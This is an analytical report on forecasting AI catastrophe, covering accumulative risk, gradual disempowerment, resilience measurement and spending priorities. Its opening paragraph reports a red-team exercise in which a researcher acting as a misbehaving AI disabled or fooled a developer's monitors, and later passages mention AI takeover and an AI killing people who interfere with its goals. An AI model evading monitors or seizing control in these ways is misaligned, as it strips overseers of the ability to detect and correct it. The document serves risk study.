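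If AI systems are no longer limited by ability, safety will depend on alignment and on safeguards such as monitoring. In a separate project, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's monitoring by having a METR researcher spend weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the plan almost immediately, so METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty doing the same. That protection lasts only while AI systems have to write their plans where a monitor can read them.

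## Threat models in which AI itself wears down society's resilience

Stix and colleagues worry that people will give AI systems so much access that a single malfunction causes a disaster. AI could also make society more fragile without any large failure, if many small harms weaken institutions over time or if institutions stop needing people. Vulnerability would then depend on what AI has already done, so a forecaster couldn't estimate it once and apply the same figure to every later trigger.

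### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause extinction or a decline from which humanity never recovers. A decisive risk involves one sudden, enormous event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources to make paperclips. An accumulative risk builds up through many smaller harms that gradually weaken the economy, politics or public trust, until an event that a healthier society would have survived causes a permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

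In an accumulative catastrophe, AI mostly worsens the preconditions, and the final trigger needn't involve AI. Suppose a great war or pandemic strikes every ten years on average, and years of AI harms raise each one's chance of ending civilization from 0.1% to 1%. The total risk over 30 years then rises from 0.3% to 3%. AI is responsible for the whole increase, but someone who counted only AI attacks and accidents would miss it.

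Kasirzadeh's method comes from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another. She traces a disturbance through four stages: something small goes wrong, the effect spreads to connected parts, the effects amplify one another, and the whole system changes abruptly at some threshold. For example, one power station's failure can cascade through a grid. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, describes a similar danger in farming. If farms rely on AI for irrigation and pest control, one error can spread quickly through the food supply, and communities may lose the local knowledge they would need to cope.

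The distinction also affects the technical plateau, the survival story in which nobody ever builds extremely powerful AI. Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objected in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025) that weaker AI could still wear society down. Cappelen and colleagues replied that a world with AI able to cause extinction over hundreds of years wouldn't count as a plateau. This keeps their scheme consistent, but it means whether AI counts as extremely powerful depends partly on how fragile society is. A forecaster therefore needs a view on society's resilience even to estimate the probability of a plateau.

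### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh's main example, "the perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The acronym stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Mass surveillance has spread to democracies, the world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and household devices form networks that can attack power grids.

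In this scenario, an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI has already made unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful and divided to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks make worse mistakes as conditions become more volatile. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilization may never recover.

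The example doesn't fit the hypothesis very well. Kasirzadeh claims that a modest event could bring down a weakened society, but simultaneous blackouts on three continents would be a disaster for a healthy one too. The MIT study counted blackouts across several countries as catastrophic harm, so by its definition the trigger alone is a catastrophe. To see what the accumulated harms contribute, one would have to compare the outcome with that of the same attack on the society of 2025.

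Some of the five harms also contribute little to the catastrophe in the scenario. Distrust hampers the recovery and unstable markets deepen the crash, but Kasirzadeh doesn't explain how surveillance or lost rights make the blackouts worse. Mass surveillance might even help a government restore order faster.

### What coupling does to the arithmetic

In an accumulative model, unlike in the two-factor formula, each disruption changes the danger of the next. Suppose society faces ten disruptions, and the first has a probability p of becoming a catastrophe. Each time society survives, the probability for the next disruption is k times what it was before. The chance of at least one catastrophe is then

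P = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − kp)(1 − k²p) … (1 − k⁹p)

If k is above 1, damage accumulates. If k is below 1, society learns from each disruption or strengthens its defences. With p at 2% (all the numbers here are invented), the results are:

| Effect of surviving a disruption | Danger of the tenth disruption | Chance of catastrophe over all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Raises the next danger by 30% (k = 1.3) | 21% | 60% |
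| No effect (k = 1) | 2% | 18% |
| Lowers the next danger by 30% (k = 0.7) | 0.08% | 6% |

Three forecasters could agree on the number of disruptions and the danger of the first one, yet give total risk estimates that differ tenfold because they disagree about k, the factor by which each disruption multiplies the risk from the next. Surviving the early disruptions would do little to settle their disagreement. If the first disruption carries a 2% risk, society has an 83% chance of surviving the first five when k is 1.3 and a 95% chance when k is 0.7. Someone who initially thought these two values equally likely should still give 1.3 a 47% chance after society survives all five. Yet the next five disruptions carry a 52% risk if k is 1.3 and a risk of less than 1% if k is 0.7.

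Time to recover between disruptions also matters. Kasirzadeh draws accumulating damage as a zigzag line to allow for temporary recoveries. Suppose each disruption raises the danger by 30%, but society undoes half of any increase above the original 2% before the next one. The danger of a single disruption then never rises above 2.9%, and the total danger over ten disruptions is 23%, compared with 60% without recovery. If society undoes less than roughly a quarter of the excess each time, the danger keeps climbing until collapse is certain.

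Whether k is above or below 1 is an empirical question, and the answer may differ by type of harm. A bank that survives a hack may buy better defences, while people who have fallen for a deepfake may stop believing genuine videos.

### Losing influence without a trigger

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any of the disruptions that even the coupled model relies on. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served people reasonably well because they needed people to function. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create things and pass them on. If AI systems do all this better and more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people, and people will have less influence over institutions. Companies and countries that keep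 humans involved will lose out to those that don't.

The argument doesn't require misaligned AI. Companies and states will run many AI systems, which may do exactly what these organisations want. If the organisations served people only because they needed them, people would still lose influence once that need ended. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) applies this to government. In its account, institutions come to see human judgment as an expensive bottleneck and gradually remove it. Citizens keep their votes and officials keep their formal authority, but automated processes make the real decisions.

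Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing the problem might not be enough to stop it, because changes in one area speed up changes in the others. A government could protect jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing workers could spend some of those profits lobbying against the law and influencing public opinion. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models this kind of loop mathematically for one person, whose reliance on an AI adviser changes over time with the advice. The model makes the argument more precise, but it isn't evidence that the loop is occurring in society.

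Counting triggers would miss this scenario, because with no triggers r is zero and the two-factor formula gives a 0% chance of catastrophe however vulnerable society is. A forecaster would need to know how fast people are losing influence and at what point they can no longer win it back. If influence fell by 5% a year and the point of no return were 30% of today's level, the loss would become permanent after about 23 years. At 2% a year, it would take about 60 years. Nobody knows how to measure influence as a percentage of today's level, or whether a point of no return exists.

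In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) focus on whether people can still take back authority they have given to AI systems. They write that giving AI systems authority isn't permanent disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the systems and have institutions able to revise the arrangement. This suggests more practical questions for a panel of forecasters, such as whether a government could take its tax office back from an AI system within a year.

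The Alignment Forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* gives a reason to worry less about gradual disempowerment. An AI takeover or AI-assisted coup may become apparent only when it is too late to respond. Gradual disempowerment is slower, so people can study it as it happens and use powerful AI to help them respond, provided the AI isn't badly misaligned. This is a good argument for putting takeover first, but it assumes that people will still have enough influence to act once they understand the problem. Cappelen and colleagues point out that the more widely an economy uses AI, the harder the AI becomes to remove.

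### Missing thresholds and recovery from collapse

Kasirzadeh doesn't specify how much damage a society can take before it collapses. She suggests that researchers could set critical thresholds using past trends, expert judgment and constant monitoring, but leaves that work to others. Without a threshold, the hypothesis is hard to test, because its supporters can always say that a society that hasn't collapsed is still below the threshold.

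She does answer a related objection, that the model is too complex and unpredictable to be useful. She considers the complexity an advantage because AI's effects on society are interconnected, which a simple story about paperclips hides. She wants researchers to look for early warning signs and simulate how harms interact. That is a sensible programme, but until someone carries it out, forecasters can't get a probability from the hypothesis.

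Another objection is that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing the ability to rebuild. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilization, citing Covid-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast trouble can spread, but most economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could share vaccines and supplies. This suggests that close connections can help recovery, whereas her argument requires evidence that they make it impossible.

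*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) adopts Kasirzadeh's two categories but cites earlier work that estimates an extremely low probability of irrecoverable collapse. If one collapse in 20 were permanent, the 60% in the coupled example would mean a 3% existential risk. Kasirzadeh allows for a weaker version of her hypothesis that is easier to believe, in which harms accumulate into a catastrophe that humanity survives.

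### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes things worse. They describe a society sliding towards disaster without much opposition, but people have often revolted against disruptive technology. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička expects stronger resistance this time because many of the workers AI displaces will be highly skilled and better able to organize.

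Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union regulates markets more strictly and protects workers better than the United States does, while China's government tightly controls both AI and public debate. AI will therefore spread at different speeds and in different ways. If people in one region see another region's institutions fail, they may have time to choose differently.

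Kasirzadeh does include some resistance, but it can make matters worse. When governments increase surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Jedlička also thinks resistance could do harm, because fear of advanced AI could split society into hostile camps and cause a major upheaval before the technology arrives. In the coupled model, protest lowers k if it leads to better laws and raises k if it leads to repression or civil conflict.

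Past protests against automation have mostly just delayed it. Cappelen and colleagues know of no good example of a society permanently banning automation in some field because of labour unrest. Their closest example is New Jersey, which still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol. They add that unrest in one country has little influence on policy in another. Delay might still be enough if a society used the time to strengthen its institutions.

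### Evidence that AI harms compound

The best data so far concern individual users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones in which Claude could give users false beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over decisions that should express their own values. The most common severe problem, a serious risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Even a rate of one in 10,000 would affect many people if it applied to ChatGPT, which had over 800 million weekly users. If each had one conversation a week, over 80,000 conversations a week would have the problem.

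Among user-rated conversations, moderate and severe cases seemed to become more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, though the mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. They also found that users rated these conversations more favourably than average. This matters for k because developers train AI systems partly on people's preferences. If people like answers that weaken their judgment, training may produce more of them. A reward model, which scores answers during training, sometimes scored the disempowering answer higher even though developers had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers.

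Sharma and colleagues argue that such effects compound, because someone who acts on false beliefs ends up in circumstances that reflect those beliefs. Some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and others regretted sending messages it had written. But privacy restrictions limited the researchers to single conversations, so they couldn't check whether the effects grew over time.

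Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why better evidence is hard to get. Slow harm has no dramatic moment that draws attention. Causes are hard to separate, since loneliness may lead someone to use a chatbot, the chatbot may make them lonelier, or both. Researchers also have to decide what to measure and for how long, and an average may hide harm to one group.

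Research on social media gives mixed evidence on whether harms accumulate. People who received approval for expressing moral outrage online expressed more of it later, which looks like a compounding effect. But when researchers followed adolescents, social media use was associated with better moods for some, worse moods for others and little change for the rest. Some studies have found that AI companions briefly reduce loneliness. Li and colleagues treat the ways AI harms might accumulate as hypotheses to test, and don't assume that repeated use is harmful.

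All of this falls far short of showing that one AI harm makes a country more likely to collapse under the next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* accepts that dangers can come from interactions between AI and infrastructure even when safeguards limit each narrowly defined harm, but that doesn't settle whether k is above 1. Researchers could get closer to an answer by following organisations that suffer several AI incidents and comparing the damage from later incidents with the damage from earlier ones.

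### Governing slow damage

Kasirzadeh thinks decisive and accumulative risks need different forms of government oversight, and she would use both. For decisive risks, she favors central control, including international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency plans, much as with nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she favors a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find, so that somebody notices when moderate damage in several sectors adds up. At present, one set of rules and experts deals with harms such as discrimination and another deals with catastrophes, and she worries that dangers can build up unnoticed between them.

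She also wants safety researchers to give as much attention to how social harms compound as to how a superintelligence might fail. The case for splitting attention equally depends heavily on k. If societies learn from most AI harms, preventing those harms still protects the people they would hurt but does much less to prevent extinction.

Waiting for accidents to prompt action is especially risky if damage accumulates out of sight. Vredenburgh gives the example of banks, which held less and less cash over decades of deregulation. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so isolated failures didn't lead to stricter rules. The system withstood shocks until reserves fell below a tipping point. After the financial crisis, central banks made more use of stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock. Vredenburgh wants similar tests of how vulnerable social systems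 are to AI.

Vredenburgh also sees a problem with the precautionary principle, which roughly tells decision-makers to avoid policies with a significant chance of very serious harm. A regulator who considers AI products one at a time will find that each adds a lot of value and hardly any risk, and may approve them all. If the regulator considered them together, the combined risk might seem too high. The principle doesn't specify which approach to take, and she expects politicians to take the narrower one, as they often have with climate change.

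## Whether societal resilience can be measured well enough to use in a forecast

Vredenburgh's stress tests for society would require measuring how resilient a society is before a shock arrives. So would any forecast that gives one probability for a resilient world and another for a fragile one, because the forecaster has to define "resilient" and someone has to check later which world came about. The MIT study's ratings of sector vulnerability can't be used for this, since they only record experts' opinions on a five-point scale. Researchers have proposed other measures for AI, but none has yet been tested against a real disaster. The closest historical test is Covid-19, which began just after an index of health preparedness was published.

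### What there is to measure

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides resilience into the four abilities in the first section's definition. For cyberattacks, multi-factor authentication helps a society resist, and dividing networks into segments helps it absorb an attack, because the segments the attacker hasn't reached keep working. Offline backups let it recover without paying a ransom, and incident reports help it adapt. For biological attacks, the corresponding examples are DNA screening, contact tracing, vaccine stockpiles and stronger international rules. Resistance covers anything that makes a shock less likely or less severe before it happens, so it includes measures that lower r instead of v.

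Bengio and colleagues call current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested". Procedures for responding to cyberattacks are fairly mature, while software that detects AI-generated content is at an early stage. The examples Bengio and colleagues give come from dangers that didn't involve AI, and there is little evidence of how well most of the measures would work against dangers that do. A forecaster can therefore count a country's measures without knowing how much each one lowers v.

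The measures also depend on one another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. A resilience score for airports alone would not have accounted for the road and rail delays.

### The Societal Capacity Assessment Framework

The most direct attempt to measure resilience to AI is by Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*. They adapt a two-step method from disaster research. An assessor first defines the concepts that should affect how a society fares, then picks measurable indicators to stand in for each. The data can come from official statistics, questionnaires for officials or the judgment of outside experts. The framework has three categories, shown here with some of what Gandhi and colleagues found when they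 tried it on cyberattacks against Australia:

| Category | What it covers | Findings for Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that expose a society to harm | 97% internet penetration; 30.5% of businesses with ten or more employees had cyber incidents (OECD average 19.5%) |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding to a shock and recovering straight afterwards | A national response centre open day and night; 1.8 million developers on the coding site GitHub |
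| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the medium and long term | Top tier of a United Nations agency's cybersecurity index; 15% of government entities met required practices in 2024 |

In the last row, the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, treats Australia as a model for other countries, while the Australian Signals Directorate, the government's own cyber agency, found that 85% of government entities fell short. These findings may both be right if scores on the UN index depend mostly on laws and strategies.

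Other indicators are hard to use in a forecast. The number of GitHub developers is used as a proxy for the number of cybersecurity professionals, but most developers do other work. The number of attacks a country suffers is listed under vulnerability, but attacks are triggers, so using this number to estimate v would count them twice. The vulnerability category is also narrower than v, which depends on all three categories.

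The Australian trial, which Gandhi and colleagues carried out themselves, appears to be the framework's only application so far. They didn't calculate an overall score, and they had trouble interpreting the data because they hadn't defined an ideal level of resilience or collected comparable figures for other countries. One entry is a B− that the AI model Claude gave Australia's plans for chemical and biological incidents when comparing them with a NATO standard. Their firmest conclusion is that Australia may have room to improve in areas such as medical stockpiles and government cybersecurity. That could help a minister set a budget, but it isn't a measured level of resilience that a forecasting question could specify.

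The framework doesn't yet cover loss of control, because Gandhi and colleagues thought the necessary definitions weren't developed enough. Its categories are also new, as an earlier workshop version, also called *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, used vulnerability, resilience capital and transformation potential instead.

GCSCC's *Reviewing the Impacts of National AI Readiness Assessments* describes how an Oxford research centre piloted a related tool, its National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric, in Mongolia in February 2025 by leading structured discussions with people there. The pilot shows that such an assessment is practical. Researchers would have to wait for attacks and compare countries to learn whether a good result predicts less damage.

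### The Global Health Security Index and Covid-19

Researchers have made that comparison for pandemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative published the Global Health Security Index in October 2019 with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The index, which also supplied many of the biological indicators in the Australian trial, scores 195 countries from 0 to 100 on 140 questions about prevention, detection, response, health systems, international commitments and wider risks such as ineffective government. According to *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse*, most published comparisons of the scores with the scale of the COVID-19 epidemic found that the index failed.

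Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses*, ranked 36 OECD members, most of them rich, by their performance up to 15 May 2020, giving equal weight to cases, deaths, tests and recoveries. The United States ranked first on the index but 32nd on performance, and the United Kingdom ranked second on the index but 35th on performance. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, performed best. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.41, so countries that looked better prepared tended to do worse.

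Some of that result comes from poor data. Abbey and colleagues list a recovery rate of 124% for New Zealand, which is impossible, and rates below 1% for the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Spain and Norway. The recovery rate made up a quarter of each country's performance score, so that quarter depended partly on how the country kept its records.

Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries with higher index scores again had more deaths per million up to 1 July 2020, with a correlation of +0.31. Once they accounted for other differences between countries, the score no longer predicted deaths, but each extra percentage point of the population aged 65 or over went with 10% more deaths. Rich countries tend to have both high scores and old populations, which makes preparedness look harmful in a simple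 comparison. They also tend to be better at diagnosing and recording causes of death.

Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, tried to correct for both problems in 183 countries. To account for under-reporting, they used estimates of excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. To account for age, they divided each country's excess deaths by the number of people it would have lost if Covid-19 had killed each age group at the American rate. A country that would have lost 10,000 people at American rates but had 20,000 excess deaths has a ratio of 2.

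The correlation between the index and excess deaths was +0.11 before correcting for age and −0.39 after, so higher scores went with fewer deaths once age was taken into account. After also adjusting for national income, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, compared with a world average of 1.79.

In a follow-up, *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*, Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024) report that official counts included about 75% of estimated Covid-19 deaths in high-income countries and 9% in sub-Saharan Africa. After adjustment for under-reporting, age and income, a 10% higher preparedness score was associated with about 10% fewer deaths 300 days into a country's outbreak. The 95% confidence interval ran from no reduction to 19.5%.

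These results depend heavily on who estimated the deaths. Both studies used figures from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, an American research group. When the 2023 team switched to estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*, the overall index no longer predicted fewer deaths. Of its categories, only the one for wider risks still did. In countries that scored below 40, the institute's estimates were generally two to three times the WHO's. Many of those countries lack reliable death records, so all three groups filled the gaps with statistical models. Three of the 2023 paper's eight authors also worked at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helps produce the index.

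*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, July 2026) avoided most of this guesswork by using only countries with complete monthly death records, 59 in all. Countries with higher index scores tended to have lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But when advanced and emerging economies were analysed separately, the relation weakened and was not statistically significant in most years. Smaller groups make any relation harder to detect, so preparedness may still help among similar countries. Jang and colleagues think the index mostly reflects broader differences in wealth and institutions, which seems the safest reading of the evidence so far.

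Whether the index appears to predict death rates also depends on when it is tested. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed major European Union countries and the United Kingdom. Early in the pandemic, countries with higher scores tended to have higher death rates, with a correlation of +0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates.

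New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower age-adjusted excess mortality except on islands, where they had no meaningful relation to it. Islands could more easily keep the virus out by closing their borders, whatever the state of their hospitals.

### Capacity on paper and capacity used

The United States still had the highest score in the world in 2021, but after the age correction it came only 41st among 57 high-income countries. Ledesma and colleagues point to states that followed different strategies, rules that delayed testing equipment, and contradictory public messages. The country had the laboratories and experts but used them poorly. Ledesma and colleagues describe the index as an inventory of resources and plans that was never meant to predict how a country would respond.

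Ledesma and colleagues found that the death ratio was most strongly related to the quality of government. Its correlation with government effectiveness was −0.60, compared with −0.29 for the health system category. A forecaster of AI risk may therefore learn more from general evidence that a government can make decisions and carry them out than from a list of its AI policies. Because this is a comparison between countries, it doesn't show that a country which raised its score by ten points would suffer fewer deaths, though they sometimes write as if it did.

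The gap between having a capacity and using it could be just as wide for AI. An inventory of capacities would have counted the shutdown system in *AI 2027* as a strength, although nobody uses it in the race ending. It would also have counted the commercial AI models whose filters blocked Hugging Face's requests during the July break-in.

Timed drills could show more, for example by measuring how long officials take to get a data centre switched off. The health index had an indicator for whether countries practised their response plans, but that indicator had no clear relation with deaths. A drill's results are probably more informative than whether a country held one.

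A measure as weak as the health index would help a forecaster only a little. If scores and outcomes both followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.39 would give a country with an above-average score about a 63% chance of a better-than-average outcome. The forecaster in the first section thought the sturdy and fragile worlds equally likely, and put the ten-year risk at 2% in the sturdy world and 16% in the fragile one. If a resilience score identified the right world 63% of the time, that forecaster should put the risk at 7% after a good score and 11% after a bad one. If the score were right 90% of the time, the figures would be 3% and 15%.

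### How to write a question that someone can settle

A usable question about resilience needs a named measure, a threshold, a date and a source that will publish the answer. The Australian figures supply a good starting point:

> Will the Australian Signals Directorate report that at least 50% of Australian government entities met required cybersecurity practices in 2028? The answer comes from its report on government cybersecurity and must use the same requirements as in 2024. If the Directorate publishes no comparable figure by 30 June 2029, the question is void.

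The 15% recorded for 2024 gives forecasters a baseline, and 50% would be a large enough improvement to matter. The last sentence is there because governments change their definitions and cancel reports. The answer would also arrive before the period covered by a second question, which asks about vulnerability:

> Suppose a cyberattack shuts down an Australian government payment service between July 2029 and June 2031. If the answer to the first question is yes, what is the chance that the service is still down a week later? What is the chance if the answer is no?

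A week without payments is far from a catastrophe, but smaller failures like this are common enough that a panel could build a track record on similar questions in several countries before anyone relied on its answers about worse ones. As with the earlier question about tests and fuel, forecasters should assume that the improvement was unrelated to the level of threat.

This question fails:

> Will Australia be resilient to AI-enabled cyberattacks by 2030?

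Two people could agree on everything that happened in Australia up to 2030 and still give different answers. Asking whether Australia will still be in the top tier of the UN agency's index would fix the wording, since that question has a measure, a threshold, a date and a source. But the answer would be nearly useless for estimating v, because Australia was already in the top tier when 85% of its government entities fell short. A good question therefore also needs some evidence that the measure tracks what happens in a real shock. Even a good measure can stop being useful if officials start working to improve the figure instead of the defences.

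For AI, the evidence could come from incident records. Bengio and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and other developers have signed a European Union code of practice that commits them to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. If the office published how many incidents occurred, how long each took to contain and which defences were in place, forecasters could estimate r and v for small incidents and find out which measures of resilience predict containment.

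## Whether separating the two changes what should be done first

Halving vulnerability lowers the risk as much as halving the rate of triggers. So even when a government can measure resilience, whether to spend money on it depends on which of the two costs less to halve.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, divide the path to extinction into three stages, each with its own layer of defence. People can prevent a catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or survive a global catastrophe and rebuild. Let c be the chance that a danger causes a catastrophe, g the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e the chance that the global catastrophe then ends in extinction. The chance of extinction is

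p = c × g × e

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "resilience" only for the last layer. Societal resilience, as used so far, covers both response and recovery if the initial catastrophe is the trigger, because c then describes the trigger and g × e is the vulnerability.

If c is 50%, g is 40% and e is 5%, the chance of extinction is 1%. Cutting c by 2.5 percentage points lowers that chance only to 0.95%, while cutting e by 2.5 points lowers it to 0.5%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times a given amount of money could halve each probability, rather than how many percentage points it could remove.

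A probability close to 100% is often very hard to halve. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, for example, the damage will almost certainly be global, so the paper favours spending nothing on the response layer and putting the money into deflecting asteroids and securing food supplies. People who think no defence could hold against a superintelligence use the same reasoning to justify putting everything into prevention. One of the paper's examples, an AI system that kills people to stop them interfering with its goals, is difficult at every layer because nobody foresees it, the damage grows in one large step, and the system can anticipate the survivors' plans.

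The cheapest option also gets more expensive the more a government uses it. Suppose the first halving of triggers costs $1 billion and each further halving costs twice as much as the last, while the first halving of vulnerability costs $3 billion. A government with $3 billion should halve triggers twice. With $6 billion it should also halve vulnerability, since a third halving of triggers would cost $4 billion. This is why Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend substantial spending on all three layers only when the budget is fairly large.

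The halving rule covers only extinction. If a catastrophe that would kill a billion people has a 10% chance of happening, halving that chance saves 50 million lives on average. An underground refuge from which a few thousand people could rebuild might reduce the risk of extinction by as much, but it would save almost none of the billion. Anyone who also cares about those deaths has a reason to favour the earlier layers.

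### Two donors who agree on the risk

Suppose two donors both see a 50% chance of a serious AI trigger in the next decade and a 20% chance that it would grow into a catastrophe, so both put the total risk at 10%. Each has $1 billion to give, and both think that spending it on prevention would make the trigger a quarter less likely. But the first donor thinks that spending it on manual controls, spare equipment and hospital supplies would halve the 20% chance, while the second thinks no amount of money would change it.

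| Donor's belief | Risk with no spending | Risk after $1 billion on prevention | Risk after $1 billion on resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money can halve vulnerability | 10% | 7.5% | 5% |
| Nothing can change vulnerability | 10% | 7.5% | 10% |

The first donor should pay for resilience and the second for prevention. They agree on the total and both parts, so asking each of them for r and v wouldn't reveal their disagreement. A researcher also has to ask how much a given amount of money would change each part. That question only makes sense once the parts are separate, which is the best reason to separate them even if the total stays the same.

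A third donor, who thinks the other two are equally likely to be right, expects a risk of 7.5% whichever option they choose. If a study could settle who is right before the donor chose, the risk would be either 5% or 7.5%, an average of 6.25%. The study would lower the average risk by half as much as the $1 billion of prevention would. Even a study that was right only 63% of the time, like the weak resilience score in the previous section, would lower it by about 0.3 percentage points, the same reduction $130 million of prevention would achieve if each dollar did equal good. *A critique of The Precipice*, a forum post about the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, calls for calculations like these, which compare the value of research into priorities with the value of acting directly.

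### Ord's risk factors

Ord's book offers a way to put a number on a precondition. An existential risk factor, as EA Forum's *Existential risk factor* defines it, is anything that increases the probability of an existential catastrophe, and a security factor is anything that decreases it. Ord measures what a factor F contributes as the difference between two conditional probabilities, where X is an existential catastrophe:

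Contribution of F = P(X | F at today's level) − P(X | F at its lowest achievable level)

Ord's main example is war between great powers. Such a war might not kill everyone, but it could lead countries to build worse weapons and stop cooperating against other dangers. He guesses that about a tenth of the existential risk over the next hundred years would disappear if people could be certain that no such war would happen. As with other conditional forecasts, this difference can guide policy only if the lower estimate describes a world in which someone reduces the risk of war.

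The first section's example had one trigger every five years, a vulnerability of 5% and a ten-year risk of 9.5%. If the lowest achievable vulnerability is 1%, vulnerability contributes 7.5 percentage points. If nobody can make triggers rarer than one every ten years, triggers contribute 4.6 points. The two contributions add up to more than the total risk because reducing either triggers or vulnerability could avert many of the same catastrophes. A government therefore can't treat the contributions as shares of the risk and divide its budget in proportion.

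This limits Ord's principle of proportionality, which says that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, the world should spend money on each in proportion to its share of the total risk. That may be reasonable for asteroids and pandemics, whose risks roughly add up, but triggers and vulnerability multiply. *A critique of The Precipice* criticizes Ord for hardly trying to estimate tractability, which may vary widely. It notes that scientists understand biological risk fairly well and mostly need engineering and regulation to reduce it, while researchers still disagree about how an AI catastrophe would unfold. The MIT experts also ranked risks differently once they assumed some mitigation.

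A risk factor can also deserve priority because it affects many dangers at once. Lowering vulnerability by 5% across ten 1% risks removes as much risk as halving one of them. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues illustrate how dangers are connected with the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway in Tenerife. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to Tenerife, and the congestion kept planes from using separate routes for taxiing and take-off. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave open whether the next dollar does more good against one risk, a group of risks or an underlying factor.

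### Adapting to AI that already exists

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue that work on the most advanced AI focuses too much on controlling the systems themselves. They define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from AI while holding fixed which abilities exist and how widely they have spread.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" traces harm through five steps: somebody develops an AI ability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use does some initial harm, and that harm has wider effects. Controls on developers act on the first two steps and adaptation on the other three. For example, a criminal might use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving access to secret files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find, let very few people open the files, and plant false documents among the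 real ones. Hiding contact details makes attacks rarer, so adaptation isn't quite the same as lowering vulnerability.

Bernardi and colleagues mainly argue that controls on developers get weaker as developers multiply. Training GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Twenty-nine organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3 by 2024. A rule that covers every system above a fixed level of ability will eventually have to cover small companies and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues consider impractical and undesirable. Controls also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less helpful to students and doctors as well as to terrorists.

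Climate policy makes the same distinction between mitigation, which means cutting emissions, and adaptation, which means preparing for the warming that happens anyway. Bernardi and colleagues cite an OECD estimate that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation. Governments can therefore fund both at once, but we can't infer the right share for AI from this figure, because the costs of halving each factor may be completely different.

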